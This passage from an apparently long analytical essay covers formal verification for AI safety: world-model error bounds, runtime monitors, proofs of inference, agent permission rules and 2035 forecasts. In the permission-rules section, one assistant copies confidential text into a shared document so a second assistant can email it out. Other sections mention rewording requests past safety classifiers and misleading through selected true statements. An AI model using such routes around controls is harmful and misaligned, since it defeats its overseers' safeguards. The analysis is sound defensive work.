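Even stating the theorem becomes a problem at the scale of frontier models. A theorem about Kimi K3.1 Pro has to specify the model's 2.8 trillion weights. At ten to a line, these would fill 280 billion lines, more than 20,000 times the length of the Fermat proof. A checker could read the weights from a compact file instead, but it would still have to process every weight the proof depends on, which could be all of them.

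With neural certificates, proposing the function V is a search problem, and AI might become very good at it. A verifier would still have to check V over the whole state space, and that check scales badly. A well-chosen V might have a short algebraic proof, but only if the controller is simple enough for algebra to handle, and a neural network usually isn't.

The best example so far of AI improving network verification is Vibecheck, the verifier that Claude Code wrote for the 2026 competition. It came second, which suggests that AI could speed up the development of verifiers considerably, but it only approached what the leading tool could already do. The competition took place before the strongest models of autumn 2026 came out, and few people seem to have tried such models on this problem. The lack of a breakthrough is therefore only weak evidence that none is possible.

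AI could also help before verification begins. The robustly trained navigation controller was much faster to verify than the standard one, and AI agents could try thousands of training methods and network designs to find similar gains. They might also explain trained networks in enough detail to make shorter proofs possible, as people did for the tiny transformers. Both approaches are more promising than applying a theorem prover to an ordinary network as it stands, because they could produce either a network that is easier to verify or an understanding of the network that shortens the proof.

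The small vision transformers in the competition would make a test that is easy to run, because α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their specifications unsettled. Some of those specifications may be false, but if an AI system could settle most of the others with proofs much shorter than a case-by-case search, that would be the first good evidence that its skill in mathematics carries over to trained networks. If it could settle them only by checking more cases, larger networks would still have too many cases to check.

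## How much a proof depends on its world model and specification

Even if an AI finds a proof that a controller is safe and a reliable checker accepts it, the proof is about a model of the world, and that model may be wrong. For many systems, the chance that the model is wrong is much larger than any risk the verifier calculates.

### The bound when the model may be wrong

A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of harm if the model is right: P(harm | model right) ≤ p. The people who live with the system care about P(harm) itself. If ε is the probability that the model leaves out something that matters, then

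P(harm) ≤ (1 − ε)p + ε.

The last term is the full ε because the proof doesn't cover cases where the model is wrong, so a cautious calculation has to use the worst outcome for those cases.

Suppose a verifier has proved a limit of one in a million, and experts estimate a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall bound is then 1.0001%. If a better verifier tightens the proved limit to one in a billion, the bound barely falls, to 1.0000001%. If the experts instead lower their estimate to 0.5%, the bound falls by about half.

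The true risk may be lower, since not every omission leads to harm, but the proof can't show that. It also can't establish ε, which is a judgement. So far, "harm" has meant breaking the specification. If there is also a probability δ that the specification permits something harmful, the bound becomes roughly p + ε + δ.

An adversary can deliberately look for omissions, which these calculations treat as random. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure tends to stop being one when people make it a target. A rule that matches our idea of harm in ordinary situations may fail once a capable system searches for actions that satisfy it. Omohundro has defended formal design rules by pointing out that engineers use them to build bridges, and bridges rarely collapse. A commenter replied that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that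 someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow all of them and still succeed. A gatekeeper that checks proposals from an untrusted AI has to guard against the second kind of builder, so its designers should assume a larger ε.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write models even when the resulting bound is weak. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because, although such an AI would need good predictions about whatever its plan depends on, people might not be able to read or check them.

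### Which domains people can model well

| Domain | Basis for the model | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Rules of the language, processor manuals | The network, the operating system, other programs |
| Digital hardware | Circuits that engineers designed | Heat, interference, defects, tampering |
| Aircraft and power grids | Known physics, measured parts | Faulty sensors, wear, unusual weather |
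| Laboratory biology | Partial theories, experiments | Unknown functions and interactions |
| Human behaviour | Statistics, weak theories | Most of what a person might decide to do |

Software is the easiest to model because people built the thing being modeled, but the difficulty still depends on what is being proved. Proving that a program never crashes requires a model of one computer, while proving that its messages never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server would require a model of every server it might contact.

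In physical systems, software may be only a small part of the risk. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect proofs about the code would leave the other 80%.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. Their alternative, a guarantee that holds for everything a person might do, is sound but can be very restrictive. Suppose a pedestrian might step into the road two metres in front of a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Even with instant reactions, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 19 kilometres per hour or less. To satisfy the guarantee, it would have to stay below that speed whenever it passed a busy pavement.

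A proof about a system can rely on a strong model of its machinery and a weak model of the people around it. The conclusion is at least as uncertain as the weakest model the proof relies on.

### Proving that synthesised DNA is harmless

DNA synthesis machines turn a file of genetic letters into physical DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to require a proof of safety before they run. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version, an AI would verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. The world model would have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

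Dickson argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state, and Google researchers' map of a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body is.

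Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

Omohundro replies that he means something much simpler, a machine that makes only sequences that a trusted organization has cryptographically signed. Verified hardware would enforce this and erase its keys if it detected tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Neither proposal needs a simulated human body, and both look far more feasible than the original.

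However, they would prove a different theorem, that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence. People would still have to decide which sequences are safe to sign, so the biological uncertainty has moved from the world model (ε) to the specification (δ).

A list of forbidden sequences is also difficult to write. A virus with 10,000 genetic letters has 30,000 variants that differ in one letter and about 450 million that differ in two, and many of them may be just as dangerous. So the rule has to cover similar sequences, and somebody has to decide how similar. A list of permitted sequences avoids this problem but delays new research until someone reviews it. With either list, a customer might order harmless-looking pieces and join them later, unless the specification covers separate orders together.

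### Verified systems that failed anyway

The best bug counts come from distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate, for example to keep copies of the same data. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and operating system, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

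The researchers found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, in more than eight months of looking. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. Those systems are much larger and have many more features, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

One of the verified systems, Chapar, relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once. Its code used a communication method that could lose or duplicate messages, and a duplicate could overwrite new data with old. In another, IronFleet, when the prover crashed, a tool misread the output and reported success, so it would have approved a program that asserted something false.

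Most of these failures occurred at the boundary of the verified code, in parts that typically have only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that focuses on this boundary and can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A proof can therefore make testing much easier by reducing how much code needs testing.

Hardware can also break a model's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which changes data that no instruction wrote to. A proof about a program's outputs also does not rule out side channels, such as running time or power use, which can reveal a secret key even when the outputs are correct.

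The clearest evidence for learned controllers comes from *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), in which researchers trained neural networks to steer a small racing car through hallways using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They used a verifier to try to prove that the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, and succeeded for seven of the twelve networks that used 21 beams. They then drove the real car ten times with each network in a hallway of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with them uncovered.

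| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

When a beam bounced off a shiny surface, the car received a reading that looked like open space. The world model did not include these false readings, and one verified network crashed in all ten runs in which the shiny surfaces were left uncovered.

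The choice of training algorithm predicted safety much better than the proof did. Without the covers, networks trained with the TD3 algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, while those trained with DDPG were safe in only 22 of 60. The difficulty of verification also helped predict safety. The two verified DDPG networks were safe in only 2 of 20 runs without the covers. For both, the verifier had to divide the starting positions into smaller pieces, a sign that the networks were sensitive to small changes.

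More recent controllers have done better. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained small networks in simulation with random errors added to the sensors and motors. They checked the networks statistically, which gives less assurance than a proof. The networks then safely controlled a real cart-pole and quadrotor without further training, which suggests that modelling some of the imperfections of real equipment helps.

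### Allowing for errors in the model

One remedy is to use several world models and require the guarantee to hold in all of them. This helps if at least one model includes whatever the others missed. A second model of the racing car would not have helped if it had also left out reflections. If two teams each have a 1% chance of overlooking a hazard, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only once in 10,000 cases. If they learned from the same textbooks, the chance that both miss it may stay close to 1%. Nuclear engineers similarly worry about software faults that affect every identical copy, and *GURU* (2026) describes using different designs as their established defence.

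Another option is to make a single model deliberately pessimistic, but every extra allowance for error makes the system less useful. In the earlier power-grid example, the batteries hold 100 megawatt-hours and must keep 60. If the controller's predictions were exact, the gatekeeper could allow a draw of 80 megawatts for half an hour. If the actual draw can be 20% higher than planned, the limit is about 67 megawatts, and if it can be twice as high, the limit is 40.

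It is better to measure how pessimistic a model must be. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a neural network to bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They prove that the bound holds in every state, including those without data, so engineers can design a controller that tolerates the difference. They demonstrate this on a pendulum and a wheeled robot. But the guarantee covers only the simulator, which may differ from reality.

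*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the racing car's false LiDAR readings as the work of an adversary and uses a classifier to model them for the verifier. This is sensible, but the researchers knew to include reflections because the earlier car had already crashed.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A monitor can check whether the conditions of a proof still hold. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) measured how often they hold for Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. Ishii proved that a simplified vehicle model stays close to its planned path and can reach the next target point at a suitable speed. He then recorded Autoware on 163 simulated routes in Tokyo, using a simple simulator and a more detailed one, AWSIM. For thousands of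 short stretches of driving, he checked whether the recorded behaviour met the proof's conditions and whether the car came within 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second of its target.

| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions met, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions broken on the way, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken on the way, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
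| Conditions not met at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The monitor performed well. The car never missed its target while the conditions held, and it missed in well over 80% of cases when the conditions were violated on the way, so few of the alarms were false. But the proof applied to only about four fifths of the driving. When Ishii required the car to come within 0.05 metres of the target, the share that met the conditions and reached the target fell to 64% in the simple simulator and 44% in AWSIM.

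The evidence is also far from a one-in-a-million guarantee. The simple simulator produced about 2,300 stretches that met the conditions. Even if they were independent, zero failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 770. Seven routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recordings because planning or control failed, and a monitor may matter most in such cases. Ishii analysed the recordings afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether a warning would come early enough to act on.

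*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists incomplete coverage, old data and badly chosen thresholds among the ways monitors can fail.

### Switching to a fall-back controller

A warning is useful only if the system can respond safely. Aerospace engineers already use the Simplex architecture, which, like ARIA's power-grid design, combines a main controller, a monitor and a fall-back. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fall-back is deliberately less capable so that engineers can analyse it.

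A monitor with a fall-back can improve the overall bound much more than a tighter proof can. Suppose the world model has a 1% chance of omitting something important, the monitor notices the problem in time in 90% of those cases, and the fall-back prevents harm in 95% of the cases the monitor catches. Together they prevent harm in 85.5% of cases, so the omission adds about 0.15% to the bound instead of 1%. Engineers would have to measure these rates, though, and it is hard to measure how well a monitor detects problems nobody has thought of.

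*Physical AI* (2026) warns that the monitor and the fall-back may also fail together because of a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing. A monitor that used the racing car's LiDAR would have mistaken the shiny wall for open space too.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a test on a real indoor robot. The researchers certified a small safety module for 77.1% of its possible inputs and used a shield to correct unsafe actions. The shield intervened in 7.8% of the robot's steps. The robot succeeded less often than in simulation, but the researchers say the safety guarantee carried over without new verification, provided the safety sensors are properly calibrated. That condition is part of ε, and the proof does not make it any more likely to hold.

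There is even less evidence about how well these remedies work over time. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) finds that most studies test a single detector, controller switch or release, not a system that developers repeatedly update. Each update can change the model, the thresholds or the controller, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

### AI help with models and specifications

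AI could also reduce ε and δ before deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it could criticise specifications and find cases where two candidate versions give different answers. People could then decide which answer is right, which is much easier than noticing the problem unaided. Ammann also wants ARIA's tools to help people express requirements they have never written down.

Fonseca and colleagues tested an automated version of this idea. Their program damages the code and checks whether the proof still passes. If it does, the specification may be too weak. In IronFleet, the program disabled the code that stops the system from carrying out a repeated request twice, and the code still passed verification. The program made changes at random, so finding suitable ones took an average of 18 attempts for one function and 8,015 for another. An AI that understood the code could probably find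 them much faster.

This works best for software, where the tester can change the code and rerun the verifier. It finds requirements missing from a specification, but it would not have found the reflections missing from the racing car's world model. An AI could have suggested reflections, since engineers already knew that LiDAR has trouble with shiny surfaces. Hazards that nobody has recorded are harder for an AI to suggest, because it may have learned from the same incomplete literature as the experts. None of the experiments described here measures how often AI finds an important omission in a physical model after experts have reviewed it, so claiming a much smaller ε is not yet justified.

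## Which components could carry guarantees by 2035

Some parts of an advanced AI system are much more likely to get formal guarantees than others, mainly because people can model the parts they designed, and nobody designed the weights of a language model.

The author estimated these probabilities by judgement, not calculation, and someone who weighs the evidence differently could easily reach figures ten points higher or lower. Each is the probability of deployed use by the end of 2035, meaning that customers or operators rely on the component and the proof covers the version they run.

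### Operating systems, compilers and cryptography

Some verified components already exist. Proofs can show that the seL4 kernel keeps programs isolated from each other, that the CompCert compiler preserves the meaning of source code, and that Microsoft's cryptographic code follows its standard, although someone may still find a way to break the standard itself.

The remaining difficulty is size. The original seL4 proof covered 7,500 lines of C, while Linux, which most AI servers run, has tens of millions. An AI developer can avoid verifying all of Linux by running each agent in its own virtual machine and verifying only the hypervisor, the much smaller program that keeps virtual machines apart. AI-written proofs make this affordable, and developers have a strong motive to do it because this isolation also helps protect their models from theft. The main obstacles are frequent updates and the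 closed-source drivers and firmware that GPUs need, which outsiders cannot verify.

Verified cryptography will almost certainly protect some frontier AI traffic by 2035 (95% or more). At least one leading developer will probably put a verified isolation layer around its agents (60–80%). A frontier model running on a general-purpose operating system with a proof for every part is much less likely (10–20%).

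### The code that runs the model

Most of the arithmetic in a language model happens in GPU kernels, short programs that thousands of threads run at once. AI agents now write these faster than experts can check them. In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), agents also proved in Lean that each kernel computes the same function as a short reference program that people can read.

One of their examples shows why testing is not enough. A group of threads copies part of a matrix into shared memory, multiplies it, then copies in the next part. If the kernel lacks an instruction that makes the threads wait for each other, a fast thread may overwrite numbers that a slower one is still reading. The kernel can still pass every test, because the threads may always happen to finish in the right order on a particular GPU. But the Lean proof fails and identifies two threads that can collide. LARK verified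 nine of ten kernels picked at random from popular software for running language models, and found a real bug of this type in the tenth.

These proofs treat numbers as exact, so they ignore rounding. They also assume unlimited memory, so they cannot rule out a kernel writing outside its allotted memory. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, 2026) deals with rounding by proving that kernels for many basic neural-network operations are correct for the floating-point numbers computers use.

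The kernels also need a program to schedule them. A server handles many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers. Because of rounding, the same prompt can then produce slightly different scores, and sometimes a different answer. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, built an engine with a proof that, for a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and random seed always give the same scores, down to the last bit.

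The first part of the proof uses induction to show that after every step, each stored intermediate value equals what the engine would get by processing the same text from scratch. The second part shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a request, whatever else is in the batch. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof, or roughly five lines of proof per line of code, compared with 27 for seL4. Vosti matched in all 5,488 test comparisons. In one configuration, the "deterministic" mode of a widely used engine matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between two ways of processing the same text.

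Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always outputs zeros would also satisfy their specification. Vosti is also slower than the ordinary modes of the leading engines. It runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It looks like AI agents could close these gaps, since the specifications are short and a checker can confirm each result. The bigger obstacle may be that developers change their kernels with every new generation of GPUs and dislike losing speed. The probability that a leading developer serves a frontier model through a verified engine with verified kernels is 50–75%. Such verification would show that the model runs as its developers intended, but not that its answers are good.

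### Proving which model answered

Safety tests and proofs apply to a particular model, but customers and regulators usually cannot tell whether a company is running that model or a cheaper one. Cryptographic proofs of inference let them check. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. *zkComposer* (2026) explains that the guarantee fails if the company substitutes another model. Users could also check an answer by rerunning the model, but only if the company gave them the weights.

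The difficulty is how long proofs take. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that in 2024 the zkLLM system needed almost 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, or about 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds for a 32-billion-parameter model, which is 40 to 64 times less. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and unlike zkLLM, Sable does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, another recent system, hides the weights and takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter on a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

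At Sable's rate, a proof for the 32-billion-parameter model takes 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. Running the model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second needs about 0.16 milliseconds per token when it processes many tokens together. The proof takes roughly 100 to 150 times as long as the computation it certifies. Researchers would need to make proving another thousand times faster to bring the added time down to 10%. Long prompts may be harder still. FlashProve's result is for 1,024 tokens, where attention is a small part of the work, while Kimi K3 accepts about a million.

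Random audits need far fewer proofs. Suppose a company gives a million answers and secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of them. If an auditor demands proofs for one answer in a thousand, chosen at random after the company has committed to its answers, the chance that the audit misses all 10,000 substitutions is about 1 in 22,000. At today's cost, these audits would add 10–15% to the computing bill.

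*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that is faster than a full proof but gives weaker assurance. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the server commits to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for the same model. The server then reveals only the values along one path through the network, so the check can miss a change elsewhere.

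*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four vendors offered cryptographic proofs of inference, and judged the computational overhead to be orders of magnitude too high for frontier models. Sable's figures suggest that the overhead is still that high for ordinary traffic, but not necessarily for audits. Companies may prefer chips that sign a record of the software they run. These add little overhead, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. There is a 35–60% chance that at least one frontier model will be audited with cryptographic proofs by 2035, and a 5–15% chance that at least one will have proofs for every answer.

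### Permission rules for agents

An agent that can read files and send messages needs rules about which actions it may take, and these rules can be much simpler than the agent. Amazon's policy language Cedar, for example, has no loops, which helps an automatic solver check a policy's properties for every possible request. Amazon has also proved basic properties of the language in Lean, including that an explicit prohibition always overrides a permission.

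Suppose a company wants to prevent its AI assistant from sending anything outside the company after reading a confidential file. The software that carries out the assistant's requests could keep a flag for each session that is initially off and turns on when the assistant reads a confidential file. The flag then stays on for the rest of the session, and the software sends external messages only while it is off. By induction, no external message can follow the reading of a confidential file in the same session, whatever the sequence of actions and whatever the assistant is trying to do.

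However, the assistant could copy the confidential text into an ordinary shared document. A second assistant, whose flag is off, could then read the document and email it to a competitor. Both assistants would have followed the rules. The company can fix this by treating everything a flagged session writes as confidential, but the number of confidential files then keeps growing, which increasingly limits what the assistants can do. Competition and impatient users will push companies towards looser rules, and a proof about a loose rule offers little protection, even though it is still valid.

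Formally checked permission rules are 85–95% likely to be common on major agent platforms by 2035. Checking these rules requires little further research, and Amazon already advertises proofs about agents' behaviour. A proof that also covers the software enforcing the rules, so that an agent cannot bypass them, is 40–60% likely on at least one major platform by then.

### Code and plans that AI writes

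AI-written proofs already cover code in libraries that millions of people use, and much of the remaining work is deciding what the code should do. Proofs that rule out crashes and memory errors need almost no human decisions, so they will probably be routine for security-critical libraries (90–97%). Most commercial software has no precise description of its intended behaviour, and its owners often change their minds about it, so the probability that most new commercial code will carry a proof of its intended behaviour is only 10–25%, even if finding the proofs takes almost no effort.

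Plans are easier to specify where an industry already expresses its rules as numbers, such as the minimum distance between trains or the maximum hours for a driver. A small program can check an AI-written timetable against every rule, regardless of how the AI produced it. Ammann includes such planning tools among the programme's possible applications. The proof covers only the plan, which may become useless an hour later if a train breaks down or a driver falls sick. At least one industry will probably use verified checkers to reject unsafe AI-written plans (55–75%).

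### Small neural controllers and sensors

Existing verifiers can handle controllers with a few inputs and simple dynamics, but a company also has to persuade customers and regulators that the proof has value. Aviation is a good test because regulators must approve equipment before it flies.

The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI systems by how much people remain involved. At Level 1 the AI assists people, at Level 2 it can act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA wants evidence that a system works reliably throughout its declared operating conditions, and more evidence for riskier uses.

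The rules are incomplete. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, is still to come. Reinforcement learning is further behind, since EASA (2026) added it to the draft guidance only in June.

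Industry is writing its own standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The two standards bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

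A neural network may win approval without any formal proof. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study with Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods could help meet some certification objectives, such as showing that small input changes do not cause large output changes. Its test case was a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last so that ground crews can plan maintenance. The study also concluded that the tools needed to scale better. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA has no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use. A company that invests in a proof therefore cannot know how much it will count toward approval.

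In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid the need for a verifier. They work with simplified collision-avoidance systems in which a large table gives the correct advisory at every point on a grid of situations. They train a network to imitate the table, run it at every grid point, and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the software looks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if there is none.

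Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units matched the table at 97% or more of the grid points. Together with the corrections, they took up almost a thousand times less space than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and over ten times less for vertical ones. The corrections make the combined system agree with the table at every grid point, but real encounters usually fall between grid points, and the table itself may be wrong. An earlier version of the method used Reluplex and other verifiers to cover the space between the points, though only for one pair of aircraft speeds. The tables for the full systems could be up to 10,000 times larger than those in the study.

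Even a product with a modest safety role can take more than a year to approve. Daedalean, which makes vision systems for aircraft, applied in December 2021 for certification of a neural network that detects other aircraft, and expected approval in 2023. AOPA, an American pilots' association, later described the product, PilotEye, as still going through American and European certification.

Some neural network will very likely be in certified use on civil aircraft by 2035 (85–95%), and the certification evidence for at least one such network will probably include a formal proof about it (50–70%). A controller trained by reinforcement learning and backed by a closed-loop proof is much less likely to be in use on passenger flights (3–8%). Industrial machines and small drones face fewer regulatory hurdles, so there is a 40–60% chance that at least one such product will have a controller with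 this kind of proof.

Sensors are harder to verify because a neural network that processes camera images needs a specification of what it should recognise. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that makes learned robot policies useful also seems to limit how much confidence people can have in them. The probability that a camera-based controller will have a proof covering the real range of images it receives by 2035 is 3–10%.

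### Gatekeepers in well-modelled industries

A gatekeeper could guarantee that every action it approves keeps a physical system within its limits, but only if it has a safe backup and a world model that is cautious without making it block every action. In the latest closed-loop competition, the largest system that any tool verified had 12 state variables, while a national grid can have thousands. To reach that scale, engineers would have to divide the grid into parts and prove that each part stays safe as long as its neighbours stay within agreed limits.

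The first commercial gatekeepers will therefore probably protect something smaller, such as a battery site, a water-treatment plant or one area of a warehouse. Engineers can measure these systems well, and most of the systems can stop safely. Ammann lists water works, power-electronics firmware and medical-device controllers among the possible targets. Savings on reserve capacity could pay for the work. But operators replace industrial equipment slowly, and ARIA cancelled the funding round that would have produced physical demonstrations. A gatekeeper with control over real actions at at least one commercial site is 35–55% likely by 2035, and one that covers a whole national grid is 3–10% likely.

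### Extrapolating to language models

It is tempting to forecast proofs about language models from the growth in the size of verified networks. An ACAS Xu network in 2017 had about 13,000 parameters. The largest networks in the 2025 competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark had 3.8 million, about 290 times as many, so the size roughly doubled every year. Ten more years at this rate would give

3.8 million × 290^(10/8) ≈ 4.5 billion parameters.

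That would be enough for a language model that runs on a phone, but Kimi K3 is already about 600 times larger.

The forecast depends almost entirely on which network one chooses for 2025. VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, also had verified properties in that year's competition. Using it in the same calculation gives about 14 trillion parameters in 2035, more than any published model has today. The competition's vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but the largest had only 76,000 parameters, and using it gives about 670,000 in 2035. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of about 20 million, so the method is nearly useless.

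The specifications also changed, from ACAS Xu rules that cover large sets of encounters to CIFAR-100 properties that each cover tiny changes to one picture. Part of the growth came from moving verifiers onto GPUs, which can happen only once. In 2026 the CIFAR-100 networks did not grow, although verifiers solved more of the instances. Closed-loop verification shows no comparable growth. In 2026, the competition's eighth year, Sasaki and colleagues used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025.

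If the trend did continue, it would give proofs of local robustness, which might show that replacing words in a particular prompt with listed synonyms never changes the model's next token. This is often false for an ordinary model, as GPT-2's results showed, so developers would have to train for it, and the model might become less capable. Few customers would pay for that in a chatbot. The proofs would be more useful for a small classifier that screens requests for dangerous content, because an attacker gains a lot by rewording a request to get past it. The chance that a classifier with such proofs is deployed by 2035 is 15–30%, and the chance for a general-purpose language model with them is 2–8%.

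### General honesty and harmlessness

Honesty still has no agreed formal definition, and a proof about trillions of weights and every possible prompt may be too long for anyone to find. Proving harmlessness would also require a model of how people react to what they read.

The probability that a deployed frontier model will have a formal guarantee of general honesty or harmlessness by 2035 is at most 2%. Developers can prove some related properties. For example, a program can check that every quotation in an answer appears word for word in the cited source, or that a mathematical claim comes with a valid proof. But an AI could pass these checks and still mislead people by choosing which true statements to make.

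### How AI progress changes the estimates

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) expects AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI takes effect. They also expect capabilities to improve fast, so both forecasts could be largely right. For example, AI might invent much better verifiers in 2028 while aviation regulators are still reviewing comments.

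Automated research would help most with technical problems, such as reducing the computation needed for proofs of inference or designing networks that are easier to verify. It would help less where people must agree on a specification, approve a product or replace old equipment. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. If that continues, specifications will remain hard to write even as proofs keep getting easier to find.

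The table gives the author's estimates for 2035 under each assumption, with signs that should change them.

| Deployed use by 2035 | AI research automated by 2028 | Institutions set the pace | Sign that should raise the estimate | Sign that should lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation of frontier agents | 85% | 55% | A cloud company offers a verified hypervisor for GPU servers | A developer abandons one because it is too slow |
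| Verified engine for a frontier model | 80% | 45% | A determinism proof for mixture-of-experts models on many GPUs | Proofs arrive a year or more after each new GPU |
| Audits with proofs of inference | 65% | 30% | A proof costs less than ten times the computation | Regulators accept signatures from chips instead |
| Permission rules with proven enforcement | 70% | 35% | Attackers fail to get around a published design | Users routinely grant agents unlimited access |
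| Proofs of intended behaviour for most new code | 35% | 8% | Insurers or large customers start to require them | Verified programs keep failing because of weak specifications |
| Formal proof in the approval of an aircraft's neural network | 70% | 45% | Regulators publish which proofs they accept | ED-324 is still a draft in 2028 |
| Gatekeeper at a commercial site | 60% | 30% | A pilot project runs for a year without blocking most useful actions | Nobody funds a physical demonstration by 2029 |
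| Robustness proofs for a deployed language model | 12% | 1% | A verifier handles a complete transformer with a billion parameters | Small vision transformers remain unsolved in 2029 |
| General honesty or harmlessness | 3% | Under 1% | A formal definition survives years of attempts to exploit it | Capable AI also fails to find a usable definition |

If the AI Futures Project is right, a guarantee that arrives in 2035 may be too late to affect the most dangerous period. Proofs for cryptography, isolation, permission rules and AI-written code could be ready by 2028, but a certified flight controller or a gatekeeper for a power grid almost certainly would not be. This is a good argument for ARIA's decision to begin with cybersecurity.
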